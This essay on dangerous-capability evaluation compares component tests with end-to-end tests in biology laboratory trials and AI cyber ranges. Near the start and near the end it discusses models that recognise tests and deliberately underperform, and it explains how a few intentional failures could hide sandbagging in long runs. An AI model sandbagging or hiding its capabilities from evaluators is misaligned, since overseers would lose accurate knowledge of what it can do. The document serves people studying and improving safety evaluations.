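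A model may also recognise that it is in a simulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and worries that the model might deliberately underperform on biological tests. The error could also go the other way, since a model that believes the network is fictional may agree to an attack it would otherwise refuse. This second effect matters less if the threat model includes someone who can remove the model's refusals, but deliberate underperformance is still a problem.

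### Evidence that a stand-in is good enough

At a minimum, specialists should compare the simulation with the real pathway step by step and agree that the difficult parts are still difficult. Their agreement is only an opinion, so designers should also look at who passes the test. If experienced laboratory workers do no better than beginners with a harmless organism, the exercise probably depends on something other than laboratory skill. But a harmless stand-in could pass this check and still be too easy, because experts will beat novices at easy work too.

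Testers can also make the stand-in more realistic and check whether the result holds. SecureBio, for example, ran a model's code for assembling DNA on a real laboratory robot. All three runs worked, and sequencing confirmed the product. That is encouraging, but a method that works only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The check also covered only the assembly step, and SecureBio stresses that it left out many technical and logistical barriers.

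Software allows a much closer comparison. OpenAI's experts found that their copy of the hardened browser was weaker than the public release. They could lawfully attack their own copy of the official version, so they could have Astra attack that too and see how much extra work it took. Companies can go further and hire testers to attack their live networks while defenders are on duty. An assessor could have the same model attack a fictional network and a consenting company's real one, then compare the results.

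Biology has no such option for the final steps. Checking a harmless organism against the real endpoint would require people, perhaps novices, to make a dangerous pathogen and show that it could be used as a weapon. An accident could infect the participants and people outside the laboratory, and success would create the threat that the assessment is meant to help prevent. The Biological Weapons Convention, the main international treaty on the subject, bans developing or producing such weapons, and many countries make them a crime.

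A licensed laboratory can legally study some dangerous pathogens for protective purposes. But its staff have training, permits, approved suppliers and safety equipment, and they don't have to hide. Even an experiment with the real organism would therefore omit most of the obstacles missing from an experiment with a harmless substitute.

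## What happened when biological assistance was tested both ways?

In early 2025, component tests suggested that AI models had become very good at giving laboratory advice. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether such a model would enable beginners to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. That summer, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial to find out.

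### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial with 153 novices. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so some already knew the subject.

The team randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and, for about the last two weeks, GPT-5. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models before learning which group they were in. The internet group had search engines, videos and online textbooks, but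 the organisers blocked AI tools on its devices. Neither group could ask another person for help.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 156 hours on five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid (a warm-up), growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which represents the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and couldn't reproduce by itself.

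Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group had made each sample. After the trial, but before finding out who was in which group, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production because the team had supplied too little DNA for anyone to reach the original mark.

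The main measure was whether the same person completed all three core tasks. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt the virus task, but the organisers supplied the DNA for it, so a mistake in cloning didn't affect the virus. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had to join the steps into a single workflow. The trial was therefore closer to a battery of component tasks carried out by hand than to a full end-to-end simulation, although completing all three tasks was very hard.

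### Results

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The model group did better on four of the five separate tasks:

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
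| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **0.79** |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, with a P value of 0.059. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least this large about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 80% of the model group and 63% of the control group succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This result calls for some caution because the team made several comparisons without adjusting for their number, and people may have attended more regularly because their work was going well. On average, the model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

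Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The team hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, although it uses much more of the data.

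### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them. The exception was the final step of cloning. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17, with the same exception.)

The steps of a task form a chain, so anyone who reaches the fifth has already passed the first four. If the models only got more people to start, the model group would still tend to be ahead at every later step, even if the models were no further use. The 22 steps are therefore closer to four pieces of evidence, one for each task, and even those four come from the same people. Treating each step as a separate coin toss would greatly overstate the evidence, because a result this lopsided would then happen only about once in 180,000 tries. When the team analysed how far people got in each task, the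 probability that the models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, which is decent evidence of some help.

Some of the help seems to have come early. In the cloning task, people with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. A faster start has some value, because a novice who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve, but it doesn't help much if the model gives bad advice on the next step.

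The main measure also required several successes from the same person. In the internet group, nine people produced the virus and five of them completed the core sequence. In the model group, 14 people produced the virus but only four completed the sequence. The model group's lead in virus production did not carry over to the main measure because so few of its virus producers also managed cloning.

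With numbers this small, that could easily be luck. If success at cloning and at virus production had been unrelated, only about two people in each group would have managed both. The actual numbers were higher, which suggests a few unusually able or persistent people did well at everything. Random assignment could easily have put one or two more of them in either group, which would have been enough to reverse the headline result.

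### What nine completions can rule out

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from the models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half.

The trial can rule out a very large effect. When planning it, the team assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence, a gain of 21.6 percentage points. The interval for the actual difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, which excludes both that gain and the 15-point gain that experts and professional-level forecasters had predicted.

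The trial could have missed a moderate effect. At the observed completion rates, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The team originally wanted a 90% chance of detecting the effect it expected. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed roughly 350 people in each group. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it provides little evidence about whether they doubled a small chance of success, and such a doubling could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

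The trial, which cost $1.9 million, also gives later studies a baseline for how well novices do without AI, which METR notes people had disagreed about. In the internet group, 55% managed cell culture, which has a reputation for being hard to learn without a mentor because so much of it depends on practical know-how. An assessor who had picked cell culture as the bottleneck would have been relying on a step that stopped fewer than half of these novices.

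### The same kind of novice at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Several of the models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were also in the Active Site trial. The control group again had only the internet.

Fifty-seven participants worked on eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had a scientific background and could program. Most did a single longer task, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

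Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the task sets also had expert scores, and the novices with models beat the experts on three. The models often did better still alone, so the novices were failing to get or use some of the help available.

The 4.16 multiplier is less impressive given the underlying scores, because novices with models still got most of the answers wrong. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical newsletter article, accuracy was about 5% without models and 17% with them. Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably involves some statistical adjustment.

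The comparison with experts also favours the novices. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use models or consult colleagues, while novices generally had ample time. Although 57 people took part, the results for six of the eight task sets come from the group of ten. Most people answering written questions received an hourly wage with no bonus for doing well. That may have widened the gap, because someone who isn't trying very hard will probably get a better answer from a model than from a search engine.

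Even so, it would take a lot of bias to explain away a fourfold difference. On these tasks, the models clearly helped.

### Why was the effect smaller in the laboratory?

The benefit seems to have been much smaller on the laboratory tasks than on the computer tasks. The interval for the computer tasks starts at 2.63, and the pooled interval for the laboratory tasks ends at 2.62. That the intervals barely miss overlapping has no special meaning, because the computer tasks measured the accuracy of answers and the laboratory tasks measured the completion of physical tasks.

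Part of the explanation is that many people succeeded without AI. When 78% of people can do a task unaided, no model can multiply the success rate by more than 1.3, and for cell culture the limit was 1.8. This doesn't explain the results on the other two core tasks. Success could have risen fivefold in cloning and eightfold in virus production, but neither increase happened.

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overestimate how useful a model is to a novice, because experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. Novices may also lack the expertise to ask a model precise questions or recognise bad answers. This explanation seems plausible but can't be complete, because the novices in the computer study were in much the same position and still benefited.

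The second explanation is under-elicitation. Participants in the laboratory used the models often, sending an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture. A photograph of a failed experiment might have given the model more information than a beginner's description. METR adds that people may need more time to learn how to use AI well, and that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. But the participants who used the models most were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so if elicitation was the problem, using the models more wouldn't have solved it. Scores on a nonverbal reasoning test did predict success.

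Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to AI models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Hong and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong advice on the cloning task, where participants had to choose which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join. This choice requires no manual skill. Researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND later examined this choice more closely, using the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, November 2026).

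The original data exaggerated how often people failed at the hands-on work. It recorded 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct pieces, and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. Many of the 56 had also requested incorrect pieces. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people who requested any materials used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had the right pieces but used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

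Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may partly explain why AI helped so little. Their reanalysis suggests that lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. It doesn't show how many of the wrong choices the models caused, because these counts cover only the model group and novices can make this mistake without help. The internet group, which had no AI to mislead it, did only slightly better, with 14 successes.

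The organisers had chosen these models partly for their high scores on benchmarks, including one on cloning. That component test therefore failed to reveal that the models would give novices bad advice about cloning. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed badly with poor prompts. This may explain the discrepancy, because a benchmark question includes everything the model needs, while a beginner may leave out the detail that determines the answer.

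### The Los Alamos pilot

The pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was much smaller. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports that ten employees attempted the procedure, which took three days. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the control group. Participants who failed could try again, and after the second round one more person had succeeded in the model group than in the control group.

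This is very weak evidence of uplift. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without o1, random assignment would have put at least three of them in the model group about 26% of the time. The researchers say the study was too small for firm statistical conclusions.

While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound. It repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none, which confused participants. Some also found the interface distracting. The problem became less severe when the researchers switched to o1. A question set would probably have missed this error, because it only matters when someone is trying to use the actual equipment.

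### Newer models

The Active Site result applies to mid-2025 models used by people with about four hours of training. The Los Alamos pilot used an even older model. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, although Active Site says it intends to repeat its study.

The newer evidence comes from two component tests, neither of which has novices do laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that earlier models made in the cloning task, and that they handle poor prompts much better. OpenAI's BioBasicsBench, published the same month, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on interpreting raw laboratory data.

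The cloning figures allow a rough guess at what better advice might have achieved. If all 60 people in the model group who requested materials had used the right pieces and the right method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group, so the model group would have had a clear lead on the one task where it trailed. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better at the hands-on work. It also assumes that novices would have followed correct advice.

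## What happened when cyberattack capability was tested both ways?

A cyberattack happens almost entirely on computers, so testers can give a model both a set of puzzles and a whole simulated attack in the same week, and repeat both with each new model. A laboratory trial, by comparison, takes months and dozens of volunteers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran both kinds of test on several models in 2026. Irregular did the same in September with two OpenAI models, one of which was much better than the other at complete attacks but only slightly better at most separate tasks.

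### Expert puzzles and The Last Ones

Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level puzzles in AISI's collection. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time and completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs.

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps over all ten attempts includes those three complete runs, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the three runs it completed.

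When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both methods put it about level with Mythos Preview. According to the news site gentic.news, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert puzzles, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3. (The 68.6% differs from AISI's earlier figure of 73%, perhaps because the set of puzzles had changed.)

AISI then tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial network on which the earlier one had got stuck.

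By this time, AISI's component tasks barely distinguished the two models. AISI estimated that six of the tasks would take a human expert eight to 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on computing. The Last Ones would take about 20 hours, but the extra length doesn't look like enough to explain a fall from 100% to 60%. The need to join the steps together probably accounts for some of the fall.

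Models still had room to improve on the ranges, but ten attempts are too few to measure improvement well. If the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as wide as six completions to three would still occur about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

### Zero Energy

AISI had planted a vulnerable route in both of these ranges for models to find, but it didn't plant one in its next test, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, calls it the institute's hardest range to date. A planted route guarantees that the test has a solution, usually one that known techniques can reach. Without one, the model has to find a weakness that the designers overlooked. But if every model fails, testers can't easily tell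 whether the models are weak or the network has no practical way in.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has three separately administered parts, a dedicated machine for the most sensitive administrative work, protected internal traffic, and software that monitors individual computers for attacks. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave it no other guidance.

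GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of its 12, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the other, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, although AISI notes that it might have succeeded with a larger budget or different prompting.

Twelve successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions, at 95% confidence. The success rates can't show which of the two Astra models is better. In that sense, Zero Energy was saturated the first time AISI used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive as saying that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster, with a median run of 15.4 hours compared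 with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra.

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Some news coverage compared this with the five months AISI spent building the range, but as Thesis9 points out, that compares passing a test with building one. A fair comparison would need human attackers on the same network.

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its earlier ranges. A battery of component tasks based on the expected attack would probably have missed some of this work, because its writers would have had to foresee the route the models took.

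### How much does Zero Energy show?

The most awkward limitation is that, as Zorz reports, an error in the range's network configuration let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into one of the company's outward-facing machines. Zero Energy was supposed to test both getting into the network and moving around inside it, but it mostly tested moving around inside, as The Last Ones had. AISI plans to give the next version two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, and to test them separately.

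Because of the error, the models beat a weaker network than the one the experts had reviewed. The result is still relevant to real companies, which misconfigure their networks too. The error also doesn't explain the difference between the models, assuming GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start.

A second gap is that no human or AI security team was watching for alerts or able to lock the intruder out, although the range's machines had automated protection. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give a well-staffed company time to notice the attack. Whether it would notice depends on how much detectable activity the model produces, and these runs can't show that because the model had no reason to avoid detection.

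AISI also had to switch off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. These omissions could have skewed the result in either direction, since a larger, messier company gives an intruder more ways in but also more to search through.

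The models' cyber safeguards were also off, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary customers. Zorz adds that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and that human guidance or better tools might improve the results.

Zero Energy is strong evidence that a model with a foothold in a small, carefully designed network can take it over by itself if nobody responds to the attack. In April, AISI could say this only about weakly defended networks with a planted route. AISI thinks the new result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical in cybersecurity.

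### Irregular's three suites

Irregular used three test suites to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that AISI later found at opposite ends of the scale on Zero Energy. The Atomic Challenges are well-defined component tasks. CyScenarioBench consists of complete, multi-stage attacks. FrontierCyber gives the model a goal to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted flaw.

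| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

In the last two rows, Astra succeeds more than twice as often as the model it is compared with. The first three rows alone would suggest only a modest improvement on a model that was already good.

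Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how the company builds its scenarios from real incidents. It works out what choices the attackers had and what each choice depended on, then creates a new environment with the same structure. The environments can include monitoring tools that react to an intruder and simulated employees who vary in how easily they are fooled. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

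### Why did the component scores hardly move?

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85% on finding and exploiting flaws and Astra averaged 100%, a gain of 15 points, which was the largest the suite could measure.

Small differences in models' success rates on components also grow when an attack needs many components in a row. Suppose a model must succeed at all ten steps of a scenario. A model that succeeds at 88% of steps will finish about 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.28), and one that succeeds at 95% will finish about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). These results are close to the two models' real scores on CyScenarioBench, although the ten steps are invented.

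The effect is stronger in a longer attack. In The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, raising the success rate on each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that per-step difference with separate tasks, a tester would need roughly 900 attempts from each model.

This arithmetic treats every failed step as the end of the attack. In practice, models can often try again, and a mistake in one step may do no damage until much later. The scenarios also test planning and repairing earlier errors, which the Atomic Challenges leave out, so some of Astra's improvement could come from recovering from mistakes better rather than making fewer of them. Irregular's published averages don't separate the two.

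Like long, multi-stage tests, component tests can reveal a difference like this if their tasks are hard enough. Judging by the examples Irregular describes, a typical FrontierCyber challenge is an attack on a single product, which is closer to a component task than to a full run. The two models were at least as far apart on FrontierCyber as on CyScenarioBench. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, another collection of separate challenges, also distinguished them clearly. Most of the Atomic Challenges had become too easy to separate the models.

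Making the tasks harder works only up to a point. The consultancy Booz Allen tested frontier models on a planted flaw and on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large piece of production software. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, every model scored near the maximum on the planted flaw and all nine scored zero on the genuine one, so neither task could rank the models. The zero is also a poor guide to what newer models can do, since Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices during Irregular's tests.

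The evasion score, by contrast, had plenty of room to rise but barely changed. An assessor who treated evasion as the bottleneck would have wrongly expected little improvement in complete attacks. Astra did better on the scenarios (59%) than on evasion by itself (52%), most likely because the scenarios require less evasion, or an easier kind, than the separate challenges do. An attack on a company with a good security team might require much more, so for that threat model the evasion score could be the most important one in the table.

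### The hardest targets

Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges into four tiers by expected difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard. Neither model solved an Elite challenge.

The tiers are only a rough guide to difficulty. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite tier seems much harder than the rest, but it can't be very large. Sol solved 34 challenges without exceeding 17% in any tier, so the other three tiers must contain at least 195 of the 226 challenges (34 ÷ 0.175 ≈ 194, allowing for rounding), which leaves at most 31 for Elite. Even with 31 challenges, a model with a 9% chance of solving each one would score zero about 5% of the time. With fewer challenges, a score of zero would be compatible with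 an even higher success rate.

Success on either of the other two suites would not show that a model can break a fully hardened real product, because the Atomic Challenges are deliberately narrow and the scenarios take place in simulated environments.

One of Irregular's examples suggests why such products are difficult to attack. Astra found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs code from websites, and used it to run its own code. For this test, Irregular had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that keeps such code away from the rest of the computer. In an ordinary copy of the browser, Astra would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox. A well-protected product can therefore require a chain of successes too, even though it is a single target. Irregular doesn't explain what stopped the models on the Elite challenges, but layered protection would produce this pattern.

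Astra did break hardened targets in OpenAI's own expert-led tests, where it had more than a day to work on the browser. Irregular may have allowed less time, or its Elite targets may be harder. Either way, Irregular's zero would be weak evidence that Astra can't break such targets.

The Elite result and Zero Energy conflict less than the word "hardened" suggests. An intruder in a network can look for the weakest of many machines and services, whereas in a FrontierCyber challenge the model has to break one specified target.

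### An independent check

Irregular keeps its scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, describe an open alternative from Fudan University in Shanghai. In one of its two parts, the model looks for 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. In the other, it starts from an entry point and tries to spread through eight simulated company networks with a total of 156 internal machines.

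GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best of the six AI systems tested, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. The same model had almost reached the maximum score on AISI's longest component tasks, so the gap between the two kinds of test also appears outside AISI's and Irregular's ranges.

Liu and colleagues also varied how much information they gave the model. At first it got only an address. When they added details such as which pages contained flaws or how the network was laid out, its scores rose to 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the network tasks. These hints turn part of a full run back into component tasks, because the model no longer has to do that searching itself. They doubled the success rate on the web tasks, which suggests that a component test that shows the model where to look can greatly overstate how well it would do without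 help. Even with the hints, the model failed two-thirds of the web tasks, so searching was far from the only difficulty.

A score of 16.1% is less reassuring than it sounds, because the applications have about seven flaws each on average. If the successes were evenly spread, the systems would have found slightly more than one flaw per application. Not every flaw lets an intruder in, but an intruder may need only one that does. The systems also found real flaws that were not on the list, including previously unknown ones in popular software.

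The two parts have separate scores, so this isn't quite an end-to-end test either. A model that fails to break into a web application still starts the network tasks with an entry point. The results also come from models older than Astra, and Liu and colleagues' judgement that AI systems are "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers" may no longer hold for undefended networks.

Their evidence on defended networks is harder to replace. Some of the eight networks have decoy machines, protective software or a monitoring operator that reacts to suspicious behaviour. The AI systems sometimes altered their attacks to get past the protective software, but also triggered decoys and left warning signs. In April, the AI Security Institute said it would test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions, both of which Zero Energy lacked.

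## Why can a long run understate what a model can do?

Under-elicitation can lower a model's score on any test, but especially on long runs. If poor tools make a model fail one extra task in 20, its score on a component battery drops by five percentage points, while one extra failure in a 20-step run can stop the attack altogether.

### How small losses multiply

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the same number as The Last Ones. The model must succeed at every step, gets only one try at each, and its chance of success at one step doesn't depend on how it did at the others. If it has a 98% chance of succeeding at each step, it will complete the attack about 52% of the time (0.98³² ≈ 0.52), but at 93% per step, that falls to about 10% (0.93³² ≈ 0.10).

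The difference would hardly show up in a battery with one task per step. On average, the model would fail 0.6 tasks at the higher success rate and 2.2 at the lower one, and testers could easily attribute the difference to luck.

The missing five points need not reflect a lack of skill. A model that can do 98% of the steps but refuses one in 20 will complete only about 93% of them (0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93). Losing track of an earlier result or running out of tokens could lower the rate by as much.

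An average can also hide a single very hard step. Suppose the model always succeeds at 31 of the 32 steps but succeeds at the other only 10% of the time. Its average success rate per step is 97%, which would give a completion rate of about 40% if the steps were equally hard, but its actual completion rate is 10%.

If the model gets a second try at each step, it fails a step only if both tries fail. At a 93% success rate per try, that happens 0.49% of the time (0.07² = 0.0049), and the completion rate rises from 10% to about 85%. This assumes that the model detects every failure and that its second try is as likely to succeed as its first. If it detects only half of its failures, the completion rate is about 29%. A second try doesn't help if the model repeats the misunderstanding that caused the first failure.

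In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps a model to know that it has failed. They let six models answer each question repeatedly. In some runs they told the model whether each answer was right, and in others only that they had saved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, repeated answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by nine without it. On TerminalBench, where models work at a command line and can often check whether something works, feedback made no statistically significant difference.

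Network attacks are probably more like TerminalBench, since an intruder usually finds out quickly whether a password works. In a laboratory, an error may stay hidden for weeks. The simple multiplication is therefore probably too pessimistic for cyberattacks and more accurate for biology.

### Running out of tokens

Noticing and repairing mistakes uses tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed six of ten runs with 100 million.

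The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates how long a cyber task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with 80% success. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from about two hours to about 14 hours.

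AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it above a capability threshold. Older models gained less from the extra tokens because they tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from errors.

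Some results were still improving when testing stopped. McFadyen and colleagues looked at ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag puzzles, and all were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early, and the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average that was still short of all 32 steps. A larger token budget would probably not have raised that average much, at least with the same agent software.

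More tokens don't help on every kind of task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the performance of all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks that larger budgets help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. The cyber results are therefore a poor guide to how much a larger budget would improve a model's written laboratory advice.

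Results also depend on how testers divide the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with a split budget. Splitting would be a serious mistake on The Last Ones, because if testers divided 100 million tokens into ten runs of 10 million, every run would stop before the point at which any model has finished.

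### Lost context and basic software

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The smallest window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens, and a long attack produces far more text than that. The agent software, which passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, has to control what stays in the window. In this study, once the text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier parts with a summary that the model wrote.

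This technique, called compaction, lets a run continue, but the summary may leave out a password or the fact that one route was a dead end. The model might not discover the omission until many steps later, or might waste tokens retrying the dead end.

AISI uses simple agent software for its long-running comparisons and limits each task to 2.5 million tokens. It acknowledges that both choices understate what models can do, but they keep results comparable from year to year. McFadyen and colleagues also used one simple, general-purpose design, and they describe their results as a conservative lower bound. An attacker with a particular target could build one better suited to that target.

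### Refusals and deliberate failure

In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra is a much stronger attacker than Sol, but it could easily look weaker if testers ran both models through a simulated attack with their safeguards on.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, likewise points out that a developer can improve a safety score by adding refusals or an outside filter without making the underlying model less capable. It recommends that testers count explicit refusals separately from empty responses. This is especially useful in a long run, where an empty response midway through an attack could look like a software fault or a lack of skill.

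A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some to underperform under certain conditions and others as decoys that kept their full ability. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

Sandbagging may be easier to hide in a long run than in a battery. In the 32-step example, a model could cut its completion rate from 52% to 10% by failing about one step in 20 on purpose. A few deliberate mistakes would be hard to spot in a record that probably contains many honest ones. With a battery, testers can at least repeat the same task many times and check for inconsistent results.

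### People who get little out of the model

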